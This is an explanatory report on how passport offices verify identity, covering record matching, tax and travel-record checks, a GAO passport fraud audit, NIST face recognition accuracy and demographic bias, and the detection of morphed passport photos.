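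Fellegi and Sunter dealt with uncertain pairs by setting two cut-offs. Software accepts pairs that score above the upper one, rejects pairs below the lower one and sends the rest to a person. They proved that, for any chosen rates of wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected pairs, their method sends as few pairs as possible to a person. A passport office faces the same trade-off between errors and referrals. None of the offices described here says whether it uses this method or a stricter rule that all fields must agree. The strict rule is easier to explain to an applicant, but it would fail people like Sarah Patel if the office hadn't asked for their old names.

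### Seven years of tax and benefit records

British passport examiners still judge residency from documents, and HM Passport Office leaves them a good deal of discretion. An applicant abroad may have to prove that they live in the country they are applying from, depending on which set of documents the office requires. DAP then gives the examiner a task to accept the evidence, ask for a translation, ask for new documents or refer the case for investigation. A driving licence counts for more than a phone contract because it is harder to get. Where mail isn't delivered to homes, a post office box may be enough if other evidence places the applicant in the country. In some countries a married person has few papers in their own name, so an examiner can accept the spouse's papers if they show a link between the two people.

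Another part of the Home Office has automated much of this kind of work. EU citizens who lived in Britain before Brexit took full effect use the EU Settlement Scheme to keep their right to stay. Settled status usually requires five years' residence, and pre-settled status requires less. Applicants can give their National Insurance number, which Britain uses for tax and benefits. According to the Home Office's *EU Settlement Scheme* guidance, software then searches the records of HMRC and the Department for Work and Pensions. It works backwards from the application date through the previous seven tax years, checking each month for evidence that the person was living in Britain.

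A hypothetical applicant, Ana, applies in October 2026 and has lived in Britain throughout those seven years. She worked in a shop until 2022, spent the next two years at home with a baby while her husband claimed benefits for the family, and has been self-employed since 2024. The software finds the shop's payroll records and her self-employed earnings up to the end of the previous tax year. It finds nothing for the last few months, which her tax returns don't yet cover, or for the two years she spent at home, because her husband was the main claimant.

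The same can happen to employees whose employer never properly registered them for tax. In other cases the records exist, but the software can't match them to the applicant. An employer may have given HMRC a different spelling of the name, the benefits office may have the person listed under another name, or the applicant may have left out a maiden name or mistyped the National Insurance number. The Home Office can't tell from the result alone whether an applicant's records are incomplete or the software failed to match them.

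The scheme's main safeguard is that it asks applicants for evidence to fill any gap. Ana learns during the application which periods the software couldn't confirm, and she can upload documents for only those periods. She can also skip the automated check, and the Home Office says it won't refuse anyone solely because of the result. It won't explain why it found no record for a period, however, because an explanation might help an identity thief. That is a reasonable precaution, but somebody whose employer misspelt her name can then prove her residence without finding out that the tax record needs correcting.

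### A missing return journey

HMRC has used government records to find people who have stopped living in Britain. Child benefit goes to families living there, and in 2025 HMRC stopped payments on the basis of Home Office travel records. The Digital Economy Act register's *HMRC ‘Customer Abroad’* (2025) lists the purpose as identifying recipients who had failed to report a change in residency, and the expected benefits as finding fraud and reducing losses. Routine sharing began on 21 July 2025, after a pilot, and the agreement runs until the end of 2030. The listing doesn't include the number of payments HMRC stopped, the number it stopped wrongly, or an error rate from the pilot.

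Such a check cannot distinguish a missing return record from emigration. A family from Belfast might fly out of their local airport and come home through Dublin, crossing a land border with no routine passport checks, which could leave a record of their departure but not their return. If the records came from passenger lists, a traveller who checked in but never boarded could also appear to have left and not returned. HMRC could catch many of these errors with data it already holds, since a parent who receives monthly pay from a Belfast employer has probably not emigrated.

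Ana's missing years and the Belfast family's missing flight are similar gaps in the data, but they have different consequences because the agencies respond differently. The Home Office asks Ana for a document before it decides, while a family whose payments HMRC has stopped has to prove its case without the money. A passport office that used travel or tax records to check residency would also have to choose whether to ask for evidence before or after acting on a gap. An approve-only system makes it easy to ask first, because it can refer any application with a gap.

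### An audit of 28 million American passports

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) investigates federal agencies for Congress. For its report *Pervasive Passport Fraud Not Identified* (2014), GAO compared about 28 million passports that the State Department had issued in fiscal years 2009 and 2010 with other agencies' lists of people who had died, were in prison or had an active arrest warrant. It looked for matches using Social Security numbers, names and, in most cases, dates of birth. For small samples of the matches, it then examined the original passport applications, travel records and any death or prison documents it could get.

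| List | Passports that matched | Cases in the sample | Result of the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 181 | 15 | Fraud probably ruled out in 9, further review of 6 |
| State prisoners | 68 | 14 | Fraud probably ruled out in 10, further review of 4 |
| Federal prisoners | 206 | 15 | No sign of fraud |
| Active warrants | 486 | 15 | Department had found 5 and missed 3 that it should have had on file |

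The 181 matches with the death file were about one in every 155,000 passports. To avoid counting people who died while their applications were in progress, GAO included only matches where the recorded death was more than 120 days before the passport was issued. Even so, most of the sampled cases had innocent explanations. One woman was alive but listed in the death file by mistake, and had waited more than a year for her passport as a result. Four other people had names similar to those of dead people and had given the dead people's Social Security numbers, which the department attributed to causes such as simple error.

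One case appeared to be actual identity theft. In January 2009 somebody applied by post using the name, date of birth and Social Security number of a person who had died in May 2008. The department issued the passport, and somebody used it in June 2009 to fly from Mexico to the United States. When the department reviewed the case in 2013, it concluded that the applicant appeared to be an impostor and that the application had contained several warning signs. A passport specialist reviewed every application in 2009, so human review failed to stop this one.

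A correct match against prison records can have several explanations. GAO counted seven of its 14 state cases as potentially fraudulent because the application had to be made in person and the prisoner was in custody. The department later cleared some of them. In some matches, the prisoner may have stolen the applicant's identity before going to prison, which would mean the passport holder was the honest person. In three of the four cases that went to investigators, someone crossed the border on the passport while the prisoner was locked up, in one case more than 300 times. All 15 people in the federal sample were out of prison when they applied, and at least nine were living in halfway houses, where the law generally lets them hold a passport.

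The warrant sample had less to do with identity. GAO set aside two cases that didn't fit. In five others, the department had found and resolved the warrant before issuing the passport. In five more, the department had no access to that kind of state or local warrant when the person applied. In the remaining three, the warrant should have been in the department's system, but GAO found no sign that anyone had been alerted to it.

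The most common problem by far was a wrong Social Security number. GAO found 13,470 passports on which the number belonged to a dead person but the name didn't, and another 24,278 with a number that had probably never been issued to anyone. It estimated the causes in the first group from a random sample of 140. In about half the cases, the applicant had given a number that wasn't theirs, with no other sign of fraud. In about 44% (plus or minus up to nine percentage points), the applicant had given the right number but the department had entered it wrongly. An online form would prevent the department's retyping errors but wouldn't stop applicants from entering the wrong number themselves.

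These errors also explain why the department's death check used a strict matching rule. Its system compared every applicant with the Social Security Administration's death records, but in most cases raised a flag only if the Social Security number, name and date of birth all matched. Matching on the number alone would have flagged thousands of living people. Under the strict rule, however, an impostor may be able to avoid a match by changing one detail.

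The State Department generally agreed with the findings. GAO made no recommendations but gave the department all its matches to review. The department had already begun making changes. In late 2010 it limited the state and local warrants in its system to more serious crimes, because it had received more cases than it could handle and could not refuse passports over minor ones. By June 2013 all 28 of its domestic passport offices could verify Social Security numbers in real time. It signed an agreement that month to use federal prison data, and by the end of the year a trial of records from Florida and Rhode Island had led it to refer three possible frauds to investigators. Identifiable errors in Social Security numbers had fallen from about 24,762 in 2009 to 12,986 in 2010, though GAO did not test whether the department's new measures worked.

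The low number of matches is weaker evidence of low fraud than it first appears. The samples from the death, prison and warrant lists were too small to give a fraud rate, and GAO looked only for particular kinds of misuse. An impostor who applied with the correct details of a living person who was neither in prison nor wanted by the police would not have matched any of the lists.

### Whose record it is

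HM Passport Office asks its examiners to use documents to establish that a life event took place and to link the applicant to it. A register entry is almost conclusive proof of the event, but it does very little to link the applicant to it, because anyone who can identify an entry in the public index of births can order a certified copy, including the parents' names, for a fee.

British examiners prefer a certificate issued at the time of the event it records. Somebody who still has the birth certificate their parents received is more likely to be the child it names, unless the certificate was lost or stolen. A recently printed certificate doesn't provide this evidence. HM Passport Office always treats digital certificates as later copies because anybody might have requested them at any time.

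An electronic lookup has the same limitation. It largely removes the risk of a forged certificate, because the information comes from the register, but it also removes the slight evidence that possessing an old document provided. An office that replaces paper with lookups needs to make up for that loss elsewhere. For people who claim nationality through a parent, HM Passport Office's *Balance of probabilities* also requires examiners to confirm the parent's identity and the link between parent and applicant, so a mistaken link in the older generation can pass to the child.

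Checking more databases doesn't show that the applicant is the person in the records. In the worked example, an impostor who typed in Sarah Jones's surname and date of birth would score 24.1 against her birth entry, the same score she would have got herself before she married. Her tax, benefit and residency records would also agree, because the copied details are hers. The score measures how well the details on a form fit a record, so the office still needs a face match, an interview or a referee to connect the record to the applicant.

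## Tests of face matching software

The passport offices that use software to compare photos do not publish its error rates. The best substitute is NIST's ongoing test of face recognition algorithms, which uses photos the algorithms' developers have never seen. NIST renamed the test the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE) in 2023.

### How NIST measures the two errors

NIST assembles pairs of photos of the same person and pairs of photos of different people, and the software scores every pair. Suppliers' algorithms score on different scales, so NIST chooses a false match rate and finds the threshold at which each algorithm produces that rate.

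Suppose the chosen false match rate is one in a million and NIST has ten million pairs of photos of different people. It sets the threshold so that ten of those pairs reach it. It then counts the same-person pairs that score below the threshold. If 780 out of 100,000 do, the false non-match rate is 0.78%. NIST can rank algorithms by their false non-match rates because it holds the false match rate constant.

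The choice of different-person pairs affects the result. Almost any software can tell a man of 25 from a woman of 70, so a test full of such pairs would make weak software look safe. NIST leaves out pairs of opposite sex in its main accuracy tests, according to *FRTE 1:1 Verification*, a summary by Neurotechnology, a company that sells face recognition. For its study of demographic differences, *FRTE Demographics*, NIST pairs different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. Even in these pairs, neither person is trying to pass as the other, which is why testers call them "zero-effort" comparisons.

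### Results for visa photos and for old photos

Neurotechnology's summary covers NIST's results as of October 2026. The company has an interest in how the results look because its own algorithm is in the test, but it reports a rival with a lower error rate in every category. The median is the middle result when the table includes one algorithm per developer.

| Photos compared | False match rate fixed at | Lowest false non-match rate | Median |
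|---|---|---|---|
| Visa photo and border webcam photo | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| The same, with head angles at least 45° apart | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.24% | 3.85% |
| Two border webcam photos | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.28% | 4.70% |
| Border webcam photo and unsupervised kiosk photo | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 13.17% |
| Two police mugshots | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% | 0.44% |
| Two mugshots at least 12 years apart | 1 in 100,000 | 0.19% | 0.61% |

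The visa photos are the closest to passport photos. They come from US visa applicants born in more than 100 countries, and most are sharp, evenly lit and taken from the front. In the current tests, NIST compares them with webcam pictures that border officers took in a hurry. Matching should be easier at passport renewal, where both photos are supposed to be good portraits. NIST used to compare visa photos with each other, and in March 2023 the best algorithm failed to match 0.06% of genuine pairs at a false match rate of one in a million. That test didn't exclude pairs of opposite sex, which are easier to tell apart, so the threshold was probably a little lenient.

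The leading algorithms have improved little since then. The lowest false non-match rate for visa and border photos was 0.16% in March 2023 and is 0.14% now. Suppliers differ much more. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that a newcomer ranked 112th among more than 350 algorithms for pairs of border photos, with a false non-match rate of 1.08%, about four times the best result in the table. It is therefore hard to estimate an office's error rate if it says only that it uses modern face recognition.

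Software also becomes outdated. In the talk *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026), the scientist who has run NIST's tests, compared two pictures of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Algorithms from 2024 and 2025 gave them a score that fewer than one in two million pairs of different people would reach. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them, and one gave a score that nearly half of all different-person pairs would reach. An office still using software from 2014 might refer many applicants whom a current algorithm would recognise.

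Adults in Britain usually renew after about ten years, and Canada's online channel accepts passports issued up to 15 years ago, so the mugshot test with a gap of at least 12 years between photos is a useful guide to the effect of ageing. The median false non-match rate rises from 0.44% for all mugshots to 0.61% for those with the longer gap, while the best result hardly changes. At the median, this would mean a modest increase of about 1,700 referrals per million renewals. But everybody in the mugshot set is an adult from the United States, so the test doesn't measure how well the software matches somebody who was 16 in the last photo and is now 26.

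Neurotechnology reports that the different-person pairs in this test also had an age difference of at least 12 years. This is fairly realistic, because an impostor of the victim's age would be about ten years older than the victim was in the photo on file. However, a younger brother might now be the age the victim was in that photo, and the test leaves out such pairs.

Grother lists long-term ageing among the remaining causes of failure, along with children, injury and very poor photos. He also put a 2004 portrait of himself into a database with 12 million other people. This year, ten algorithms ranked it first when he searched with later photos of himself, including one labelled as a driving licence picture from 2021. A test of one face is weak evidence about other people's, but finding one photo among 12 million after 17 years is much harder than the one-to-one comparison at renewal.

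### Small rates and large numbers

At a false non-match rate of 0.5%, a million renewals by honest applicants would produce 5,000 referrals. The best visa and border result in the table would give 1,400, and the median 7,800. At ten minutes each, 5,000 referrals would take an examiner about 830 hours, or roughly half a year's work. An office can therefore set a strict threshold for the one-to-one comparison. Even if raising the threshold doubled the false non-matches, about one full-time examiner could review them.

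A search of a whole database is a different matter. At a false match rate of one in a million, one search of 50 million photos yields about 50 false candidates:

50,000,000 × 0.000001 = 50

If the office searched the database for each of its million renewals, it would get about 50 million false candidates. To keep false candidates to one search in 1,000, the limit in NIST's guidelines for online identity services, it would need a false match rate of about one in 50 billion. A threshold that strict would miss more real duplicates. The office could instead have an examiner look at the top few candidates from each search, but then every renewal would need human review.

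A watchlist is smaller, but the same arithmetic applies. If it held 10,000 photos, a false match rate of one in a million would produce a wrong match in about one search in 100, or 10,000 referrals in a million renewals. That is twice as many as the comparison with the old passport would produce, so an office might want a stricter threshold for the watchlist check.

The multiplication is an approximation. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, slides last updated in December 2025, give the exact chance of at least one false candidate as long as the comparisons are independent:

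1 − (1 − false match rate)^(number of photos)

For 20,000 photos and a false match rate of one in 100,000, this comes to 18%, while simple multiplication gives 20%. A larger problem is that some search algorithms don't compare the new photo with every photo on file. They may organise the database beforehand so that the software examines only part of it, or adjust each score according to the other scores in the search. With some of these, false alarms hardly increase as the database grows. An office with such an algorithm might get far fewer than 50 false candidates, but would have to test the search itself to find out.

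The number of false matches in renewals depends on how many impostors apply, which nobody knows. If 100 of a million applicants a year were impostors, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of success, the office would expect to issue one wrong passport every 10,000 years. This estimate holds only if impostors pick their victims at random.

### Relatives, twins and chosen lookalikes

Grother's talk includes a chart of false match rates for one Innovatrics algorithm at a fixed threshold, for men aged 20 to 35 from 22 countries. When one man was born in Poland and the other in Ghana, the false match rate is about one in a million, the lowest value on the chart's scale. When both were born in Ghana, it is about 1 in 1,550. A test that mixes everybody together consists largely of dissimilar pairs like the first, but an impostor would look for somebody more like himself.

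Having a choice of victims helps the impostor further, and a false match rate doesn't account for this because it describes one attempt against one victim. Suppose a man could choose from the passport records of 10,000 men of his age and origin. At a false match rate of 1 in 1,550, about six of the photos would match his face. At one in a million, he would have a 1 in 100 chance of finding a match. He would still have to identify the matching photos and obtain those men's personal details, which would be much harder for a stranger than for a relative.

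In a search of 12 million mugshots, Grother found that some pairs of photos labelled as different people scored as high as genuine pairs. Some of these pairs were twins or other siblings, who often shared a childhood home where each could see the other's documents. Others came from labelling errors, where the police had recorded one person under two identities and the test counted a correct match as a false one. These errors make the software look less accurate than it is. In a passport database, the same kind of hit could be a duplicate identity that the office is looking for.

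Identical twins are the hardest people for the software to tell apart. By Grother's figures, they make up about 0.7% of Americans, so a million American applicants would include about 7,000 of them. If their twins all held passports too, a search for duplicates could wrongly flag all 7,000. An office could clear most of them by checking for a shared birthday and mother. At renewal, an identical twin who applied in the other's name would probably pass the face match.

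Twins are also a known weakness of face matching outside passports. Apple claims a false match rate of about one in a million for Face ID, which unlocks its phones. Grother quotes the company's warning that the chance is higher for twins, siblings who look alike and children under 13, whose features may not have fully developed. A supplier could fairly quote one in a million to a passport office without mentioning the higher risk from twins and similar-looking siblings, the people best placed to misuse an applicant's identity.

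### False matches by sex, age and ethnicity

In its first large study of demographic differences, published in December 2019, NIST tested nearly 200 algorithms from nearly 100 developers on more than 18 million photos of more than eight million people. In one example, the false match rate was 0.01% for white men, 0.025% for Black men and 0.1% for Black women. *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, written for the Security Industry Association, a trade body whose members sell such systems, points out that even the highest of these rates was only one in 1,000.

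NIST has since answered this objection. A false match rate of one in 1,000 produces many errors when the software searches a large database. Among a million photos of Black women, it would give about 1,000 false candidates for each search by a Black woman, compared with 100 at the white men's rate among a million photos of white men. The trade body has a better case for one-to-one comparisons, where a false match requires an impostor. Even then, the software is ten times as likely to accept the impostor if the victim is a Black woman than if the victim is a white man.

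Current algorithms still differ greatly. With the Innovatrics algorithm and the threshold in Grother's chart, the rates for two men aged 20 to 35 from the same country were:

| Country of birth of both men | False match rate |
|---|---|
| Poland | 1 in 24,000 |
| India | 1 in 3,700 |
| Mexico | 1 in 2,600 |
| Vietnam | 1 in 1,600 |
| Ghana | 1 in 1,550 |

The threshold was meant to give an overall false match rate of about 1 in 33,000. Polish men came close to that rate, while Ghanaian men had more than 20 times as many false matches. Rates tended to be higher for women and older people. With the same algorithm and threshold, NIST put the rate for Nigerian women over 65 at about 1 in 72. All these comparisons used good application photos, so better lighting wouldn't remove the differences. Biometric Update lists Innovatrics among the most accurate suppliers, though the algorithm tested may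 not be its latest.

NIST's 2025 slides describe a search test that ran about 858,000 application photos against about 728,000 border photos. The test covered men and women born in Eastern Europe, West Africa, East Asia or South Asia. With one algorithm, searches for East Asian women produced false alarms about 200 times as often as searches for Eastern European women. With another, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women.

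Part of the factor of 200 comes from the database, which held more than three times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women and so gave the software more chances to make a false match. Adjusting for this would still leave a factor of about 60. NIST makes the same adjustment for West African women, whose false match rate is then about four times that of Eastern European women with one algorithm and about 60 times with another.

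A hypothetical example from NIST shows how a minority in a database can get most of the false matches. The database holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The software falsely matches two different women once in 100,000 comparisons and two different men once in ten million, and it never matches a woman with a man. In 1,000 searches for each sex, about 200 women and eight men get a false match, and adding more men to the database would not change the number for women.

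NIST attributes the differences to training photos that lack diversity and to developers who don't train their algorithms to equalise false matches. Some developers have reduced the gaps since 2019. Even then, NIST (2019) found that in searches of mugshots, the algorithms with the smallest gaps were also among the most accurate. An office that chooses its supplier well may therefore not have to trade fairness for accuracy.

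An office already using software that produces more false matches for some groups can base its threshold on the group with the highest false match rate, as NIST recommends. This protects that group but increases false non-matches for everyone. For renewals, the extra referrals would probably be manageable because they take few examiner hours. The threshold for searching a national database is already so high that there is much less room to raise it.

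### False non-matches by group

According to NIST, false non-matches vary less between groups than false matches do, and they depend more on the photo. Underexposed photos can lose detail in dark skin, and overexposed photos can lose detail in fair skin. A fixed camera that isn't adjusted for a very tall or short person photographs the face at an angle. Either fault can make it harder to match two photos of the same person.

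In *The Critics Were Wrong*, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, used the 2019 results to answer critics of face recognition. It picked out 17 of the best one-to-one algorithms, whose false non-match rates were at most 0.49% for Black women and at most 0.85% for white men. These upper limits rule out a large disadvantage for Black women with those 17 algorithms, but without averages they don't show that the software recognised Black women more reliably. ITIF acknowledged that most of the algorithms NIST tested did better on men and on people with lighter skin.

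NIST's current comparison of false non-matches uses good portraits and airport photos, and reports results by region of birth. It therefore doesn't show whether older women, for example, are more likely than young men to have an honest renewal referred. A passport office could check this from its own referrals.

At renewal, a group with more false non-matches waits longer, while a group with more false matches has weaker protection against identity theft.

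### What Canada and New Zealand have published

Canada has assessed the face recognition in its passport programme separately from the tool that approves renewals. IRCC's *Assessments* (2025), published that August, contains an algorithmic impact assessment, a gender-based analysis and a peer review. Their catalogue entry describes the system's purpose but gives no score, error rate, sample size or list of the groups tested.

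Only some of these documents are likely to contain error rates. The impact assessment is a questionnaire, and it can rate a risk even if nobody has compared any photos. Gender-based Analysis Plus is the Canadian government's method for examining how a policy affects different groups. An analysis could use the office's own test results, NIST's, or neither. A peer review is more useful if the reviewers had access to the threshold and the results for each group.

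An earlier review by the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA), an independent watchdog, examined the immigration department IRCC, the border agency and the transport department. NSIRA's *Study of the Government of Canada's use of Biometrics in the Border* (2022) found that they had "limited visibility" into how their algorithms worked, though each had shown that it knew and tested performance measures and used its own thresholds where appropriate.

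A passport office can manage without understanding how its face matching network works, as long as it measures the errors. NIST itself tests algorithms without examining how they work inside. NSIRA's remark about testing is therefore encouraging, but the agency did not independently verify or audit what the departments told it.

NSIRA was less satisfied with the work on bias. IRCC and the border agency had made preliminary analyses of how their systems might affect different groups, but NSIRA couldn't always tell whether they had put remedies in place. The study focused on foreign nationals seeking entry and on international air passengers. Canadians renewing passports are a different population with different photos, so NSIRA's findings apply to them only indirectly.

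A much older Canadian document, Global Affairs Canada's *Passport Canada's Facial Recognition Project*, is more specific about accuracy. Before adopting face recognition, the passport office tested products on a mock database of applicants and a mock watchlist. With the best photos, the software it proposed to buy ranked the correct match first in 75% of searches and in the top ten in more than 90%. With poorer photos, such as those from the federal police, the top-ten figure fell to 75%. The software, tested in the early 2000s, is now obsolete, but the results show that an office can publish accuracy figures for different kinds of photo without revealing its threshold.

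An outside laboratory has tested New Zealand's Identity Check service for bias. The service compares a photo taken on the user's phone with the one on their passport or driving licence. ID Tech Wire's *No Bias Found in New Zealand's Biometric Identity Check System*, from October 2024, reports that the Australian laboratory BixeLab found no substantial racial bias among Māori, Pasifika and Pākehā users. Māori are New Zealand's indigenous people, Pasifika have roots in other Pacific islands, and Pākehā are New Zealanders of European descent. The test covered two groups, Māori and Pasifika, that NIST's regional groups do not include.

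ID Tech Wire gives no sample sizes or error rates for the three groups. With 200 volunteers in a group, a laboratory can make 19,900 pairs of different people, too few to measure a false match rate of one in 100,000. With 1,000 volunteers it can make nearly 500,000 pairs and would expect about five false matches at that rate, still too few to distinguish a modest difference between groups from chance. False non-match rates are even harder to measure, because each volunteer supplies only a few genuine pairs. If 1,000 people each try once and all succeed, the true failure rate could still be about 0.3%.

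The groups ID Tech Wire names do not include New Zealanders of Asian descent, though East Asian women had some of the highest false alarm rates in NIST's tests. The article also gives no results by age or sex. It puts the success rate for users at 94%, but the other 6% may include people who took a blurred picture or failed the test for a live face, so the figure can't be used to work out the false non-match rate. At that success rate, 60,000 of a million passport applicants would need another attempt or a person's help.

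It is also unclear how far the result applies to passports. *Biometrics*, published by DIA, which issues passports, describes three algorithms the department uses across its products. One searches the passport database for a face, another compares two photos, and the third tests whether the person in front of the camera is real. Identity Check relies on the algorithm that compares two photos, so a good result there would not show that the database search treats every group equally.

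### From the laboratory to a particular office

Critics have complained that the photos in NIST's tests are too good. NIST accepts that it can't reproduce every fault but points out that false matches differ between groups even with excellent pictures. This is a fair reply on false matches, but the critics have a point about false non-matches. In the kiosk row of the results, the best algorithm failed on 3.34% of genuine pairs when nobody supervised the camera, even with a false match rate ten times as lenient.

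A British applicant at home has no supervisor either but, unlike the kiosk users, gets a quality check and can retake the photo, so the error rate probably falls between the visa and kiosk results. For a million renewals, the lowest visa rate in the table would give 1,400 referrals and the lowest kiosk rate more than 33,000. The quality check also helps prevent false matches. Grother shows that a tiny, blocky picture can score highly against a stranger's photo, which may matter if the old passport photo is a poor scan.

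A passport office may use a different algorithm and threshold from those in NIST's results. Developers submit prototypes to NIST, and an office may run an older version. Offices often use the threshold their supplier recommends, which the supplier may have calibrated on people unlike the office's applicants. If more of the applicants come from groups with high false match rates than the people used for calibration, the office will get more false matches than the supplier led it to expect. An outsider who doesn't know the threshold can't tell which row of NIST's table is closest to the office's system.

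Tests on ordinary pairs of photos also don't cover deliberate deception. For instance, a morph blends the faces of two or more people, so a pair that includes one is neither clearly genuine nor clearly false.

NIST advises organisations to test the system they run, including by putting large batches of searches through it offline. A passport office could do this with the successive photos it already holds of millions of people. It could compare each person's last two photos and have examiners look at the failures. This would give a false non-match rate for its own applicants and show how the rate changes with age. It could also use parents' names in its files to find brothers and sisters, and count how often the software accepts one sibling's photo for the other's passport.

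## Tests of deliberate deception in passport photos

To mislead a passport office, an applicant may submit a morph, a blended photo that two people may both match. If the office lets people take photos at home, a fraudster may also show the camera a false face, or feed an image into the application software without using the camera.

### One genuine passport, two holders

*The Magic Passport* (Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni, 2014) introduced morphs to the academic literature. It opens with a criminal who is wanted by the police and can't travel on his own passport, so he calls a good friend for help. The friend isn't wanted and can apply in his own name, with a photo that blends both faces. According to the University of Bologna's *Face Morphing*, the researchers' own account, their group was the first to demonstrate that face recognition software is very sensitive to such blends.

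Checks against government records don't help here, because everything on the form is true and only the photo is false. The friend was born where he says he was, is alive, is a citizen and isn't on the watchlist. The University of Reading's *The Morphing Attack* notes that he can plausibly deny having done anything wrong.

A morph does more damage at a passport office than at a border because the office turns it into a genuine document. The passport will pass electronic checks at the border, and both people whose faces were blended resemble its photo. Border staff would have to notice the problem on each journey until the passport expires. They can at least compare the photo with the traveller, while an office that accepts photos online or by post may have only the photo.

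People have used passports with morphed photos. In Biometric Update's *Bias and morphing remain challenges in face biometrics but measures are improving*, an official from Slovenia's interior ministry describes cases that seem to have begun in 2020, when the authorities caught several passengers from one flight after they had passed through automatic passport gates. An alert Polish border guard caught one of them. The holders were seeking refugee status in Canada and had paid between €15,000 and €30,000. Ngan and Grother (2025), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, NIST's guidance for organisations that handle identity photos, say nobody knows how common morphs are. The known cases were found during ordinary border and immigration work, so the count depends on how often somebody happened to notice a morph.

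### Better face matching has not solved the problem

In *FATE MORPH*, its ongoing test of morphs and their detection, NIST also measures how often a morph matches both of the people in it, with each face matching algorithm's threshold set at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000. In May 2026 NIST's Mei Ngan presented results for five leading suppliers. Over seven years their algorithms had become much better at recognising the same person in two photos, but little or no better at rejecting morphs, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*.

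One plausible reason is that good software has to tolerate differences. To recognise somebody after ten years, it must accept a heavier jaw or a changed hairline, and blending in a second person's face may alter a photo by about as much. Morphs do tend to score lower than ordinary pairs of photos of the same person, but Ngan and Grother warn that photos taken a decade apart do too. An office that raised its threshold far enough to stop morphs would therefore also refer many honest people whose photos were old. Ngan hopes that developers who learn to separate identical twins will also solve much of the morph problem, since both tasks require the software to detect small differences between very similar faces.

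### Detection from one photo and from two

Morph-detection software works in one of two ways. A single-image detector examines only the submitted photo and looks for traces that morphing software tends to leave, such as inconsistent skin texture. A differential detector compares the submitted photo with a trusted one, ideally a live picture of the applicant, and checks whether the two faces differ in ways that suggest someone else's features were mixed in.

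Each morph detector has two error rates. The miss rate is the share of morphs it accepts as genuine, and the false alarm rate is the share of genuine photos it flags as morphs. As with face matching, both rates are needed to judge how well a detector performs.

Ngan, Grother and colleagues called detection technology immature in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4* (July 2020). Detectors have since improved greatly, though unevenly. The more recent figures come from NIST's August 2025 announcement of its guidance and Ngan's May 2026 presentation.

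| Detector and year | False alarm rate | Morphs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Single-image, nearly all tested, 2020 | 1% | Under 12% |
| Differential, the best tested, 2020 | 10% | At least 84% |
| Single-image, best cases, familiar morphing software, 2025 | 1% | Up to 100% |
| Single-image, unfamiliar morphing software, 2025 | Presumably 1% | As low as "well below 40%" |
| Differential, a leading algorithm, 2026 | 1% | About 72% |

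The two single-image results from 2025 differ so much because these detectors learn the traces of particular programs. There was already a hint of this in 2020, when a detector from the University of Bologna missed only 5% of a set of morphs made with the university's own techniques, while the other detectors missed nearly nine morphs in ten. A passport office doesn't know which program a fraudster will use, so the result for unfamiliar software better indicates how well a single-image detector would protect it.

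Differential detectors are more consistent because they are usually built on face recognition and compare identities instead of looking for traces of editing. NIST put the best ones at 72% to 90% across different kinds of morphing software, but didn't give a false alarm rate for that range. The 72% figure from May 2026 is more useful to a passport office because it was reported with a false alarm rate.

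Developers are trying to make single-image detectors less dependent on the particular programs used to create morphs. Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope*, a report of a research workshop in May 2026, describes one such system, SelfMAD. Its developers at the University of Ljubljana trained it on imitations of the traces that morphing leaves, without making any morphs. They found that it was better at detecting unfamiliar and high-quality morphs. Ngan, who had recently added morphs made with newer AI image generators to NIST's test, still described unfamiliar methods as a challenge for single-image detectors.

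A developer's own figure can look much better than NIST's. *Media Intelligence Platform* (2026), a paper on a system for detecting manipulated media, reports an average equal error rate of 3.58%. This is the error rate when the detector is set to miss the same share of morphs as it wrongly flags of genuine photos. The developers trained the detector on morphs from both older and newer methods, so the figure is weaker evidence of how well it would detect morphs made by a method absent from its training. At that setting, a million honest applications would also produce 35,800 false alarms.

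Even the 1% false alarm rate used in most of the table is high for a passport office. Suppose that 100 of a million renewals contained morphs and the office had a live photo of every applicant. A differential detector with the 2026 figures would catch 72 of the morphs and flag about 10,000 genuine photos, so only one flagged photo in 140 would be a morph. At ten minutes each, one examiner could review all the flagged photos in about a year, but Ngan and Grother expect some cases to need specialists with further training. They suggest that an office set its threshold so that false alarms don't exceed the number its staff can investigate each day. At the 0.3% false alarm rate that NIST uses to compare detectors in its ongoing test, the detector would flag about 3,000 genuine photos but miss more morphs.

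Morphs are even harder to detect in postal applications, where photos are printed and then scanned. In the 2020 test, most detectors classified nearly all printed and scanned photos as morphs, including the genuine ones. An office that scans paper photos may therefore need a detector tested on scans, or may have to work without a detector.

An office usually has no second photo of a first-time applicant, but at renewal it has at least the last passport photo and possibly a whole series. It can also use a one-to-many search. In *A Methodology for Detecting Face Morphing Using One-to-Many Face Recognition Algorithms*, Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka searched a database of earlier photos with a morph. A genuine renewal photo should match the applicant's own earlier pictures with very high scores. A morph should match them with high but somewhat lower scores, and may also match the other person whose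 face was blended into it, if that person has held a passport from the same office. The researchers say this gives fewer false alarms than conventional detectors, and an office may already own the search software. The office would still have to work out which scores are suspicious for its own algorithm and applicants.

An office could start by running morph detectors in the background and investigating flagged photos afterwards, as Ngan suggests. This would not delay any applicants, and it might give an office that approves renewals automatically its first rough estimate of how many morphs it has accepted, though the estimate would leave out any the detector missed.

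### Whether people can spot a morph

Human examiners give limited protection against morphed photos. At the workshop in May 2026, the psychologist David Robertson described an experiment in which untrained observers accepted just over two-thirds of evenly blended morphs as pictures of the fraudster. Biometric Update reports that telling people about morphs beforehand improved their performance by only 10%, and that in other studies people who check faces at work did no better than others. Robertson recommended choosing border staff with an unusual natural talent for recognising strangers.

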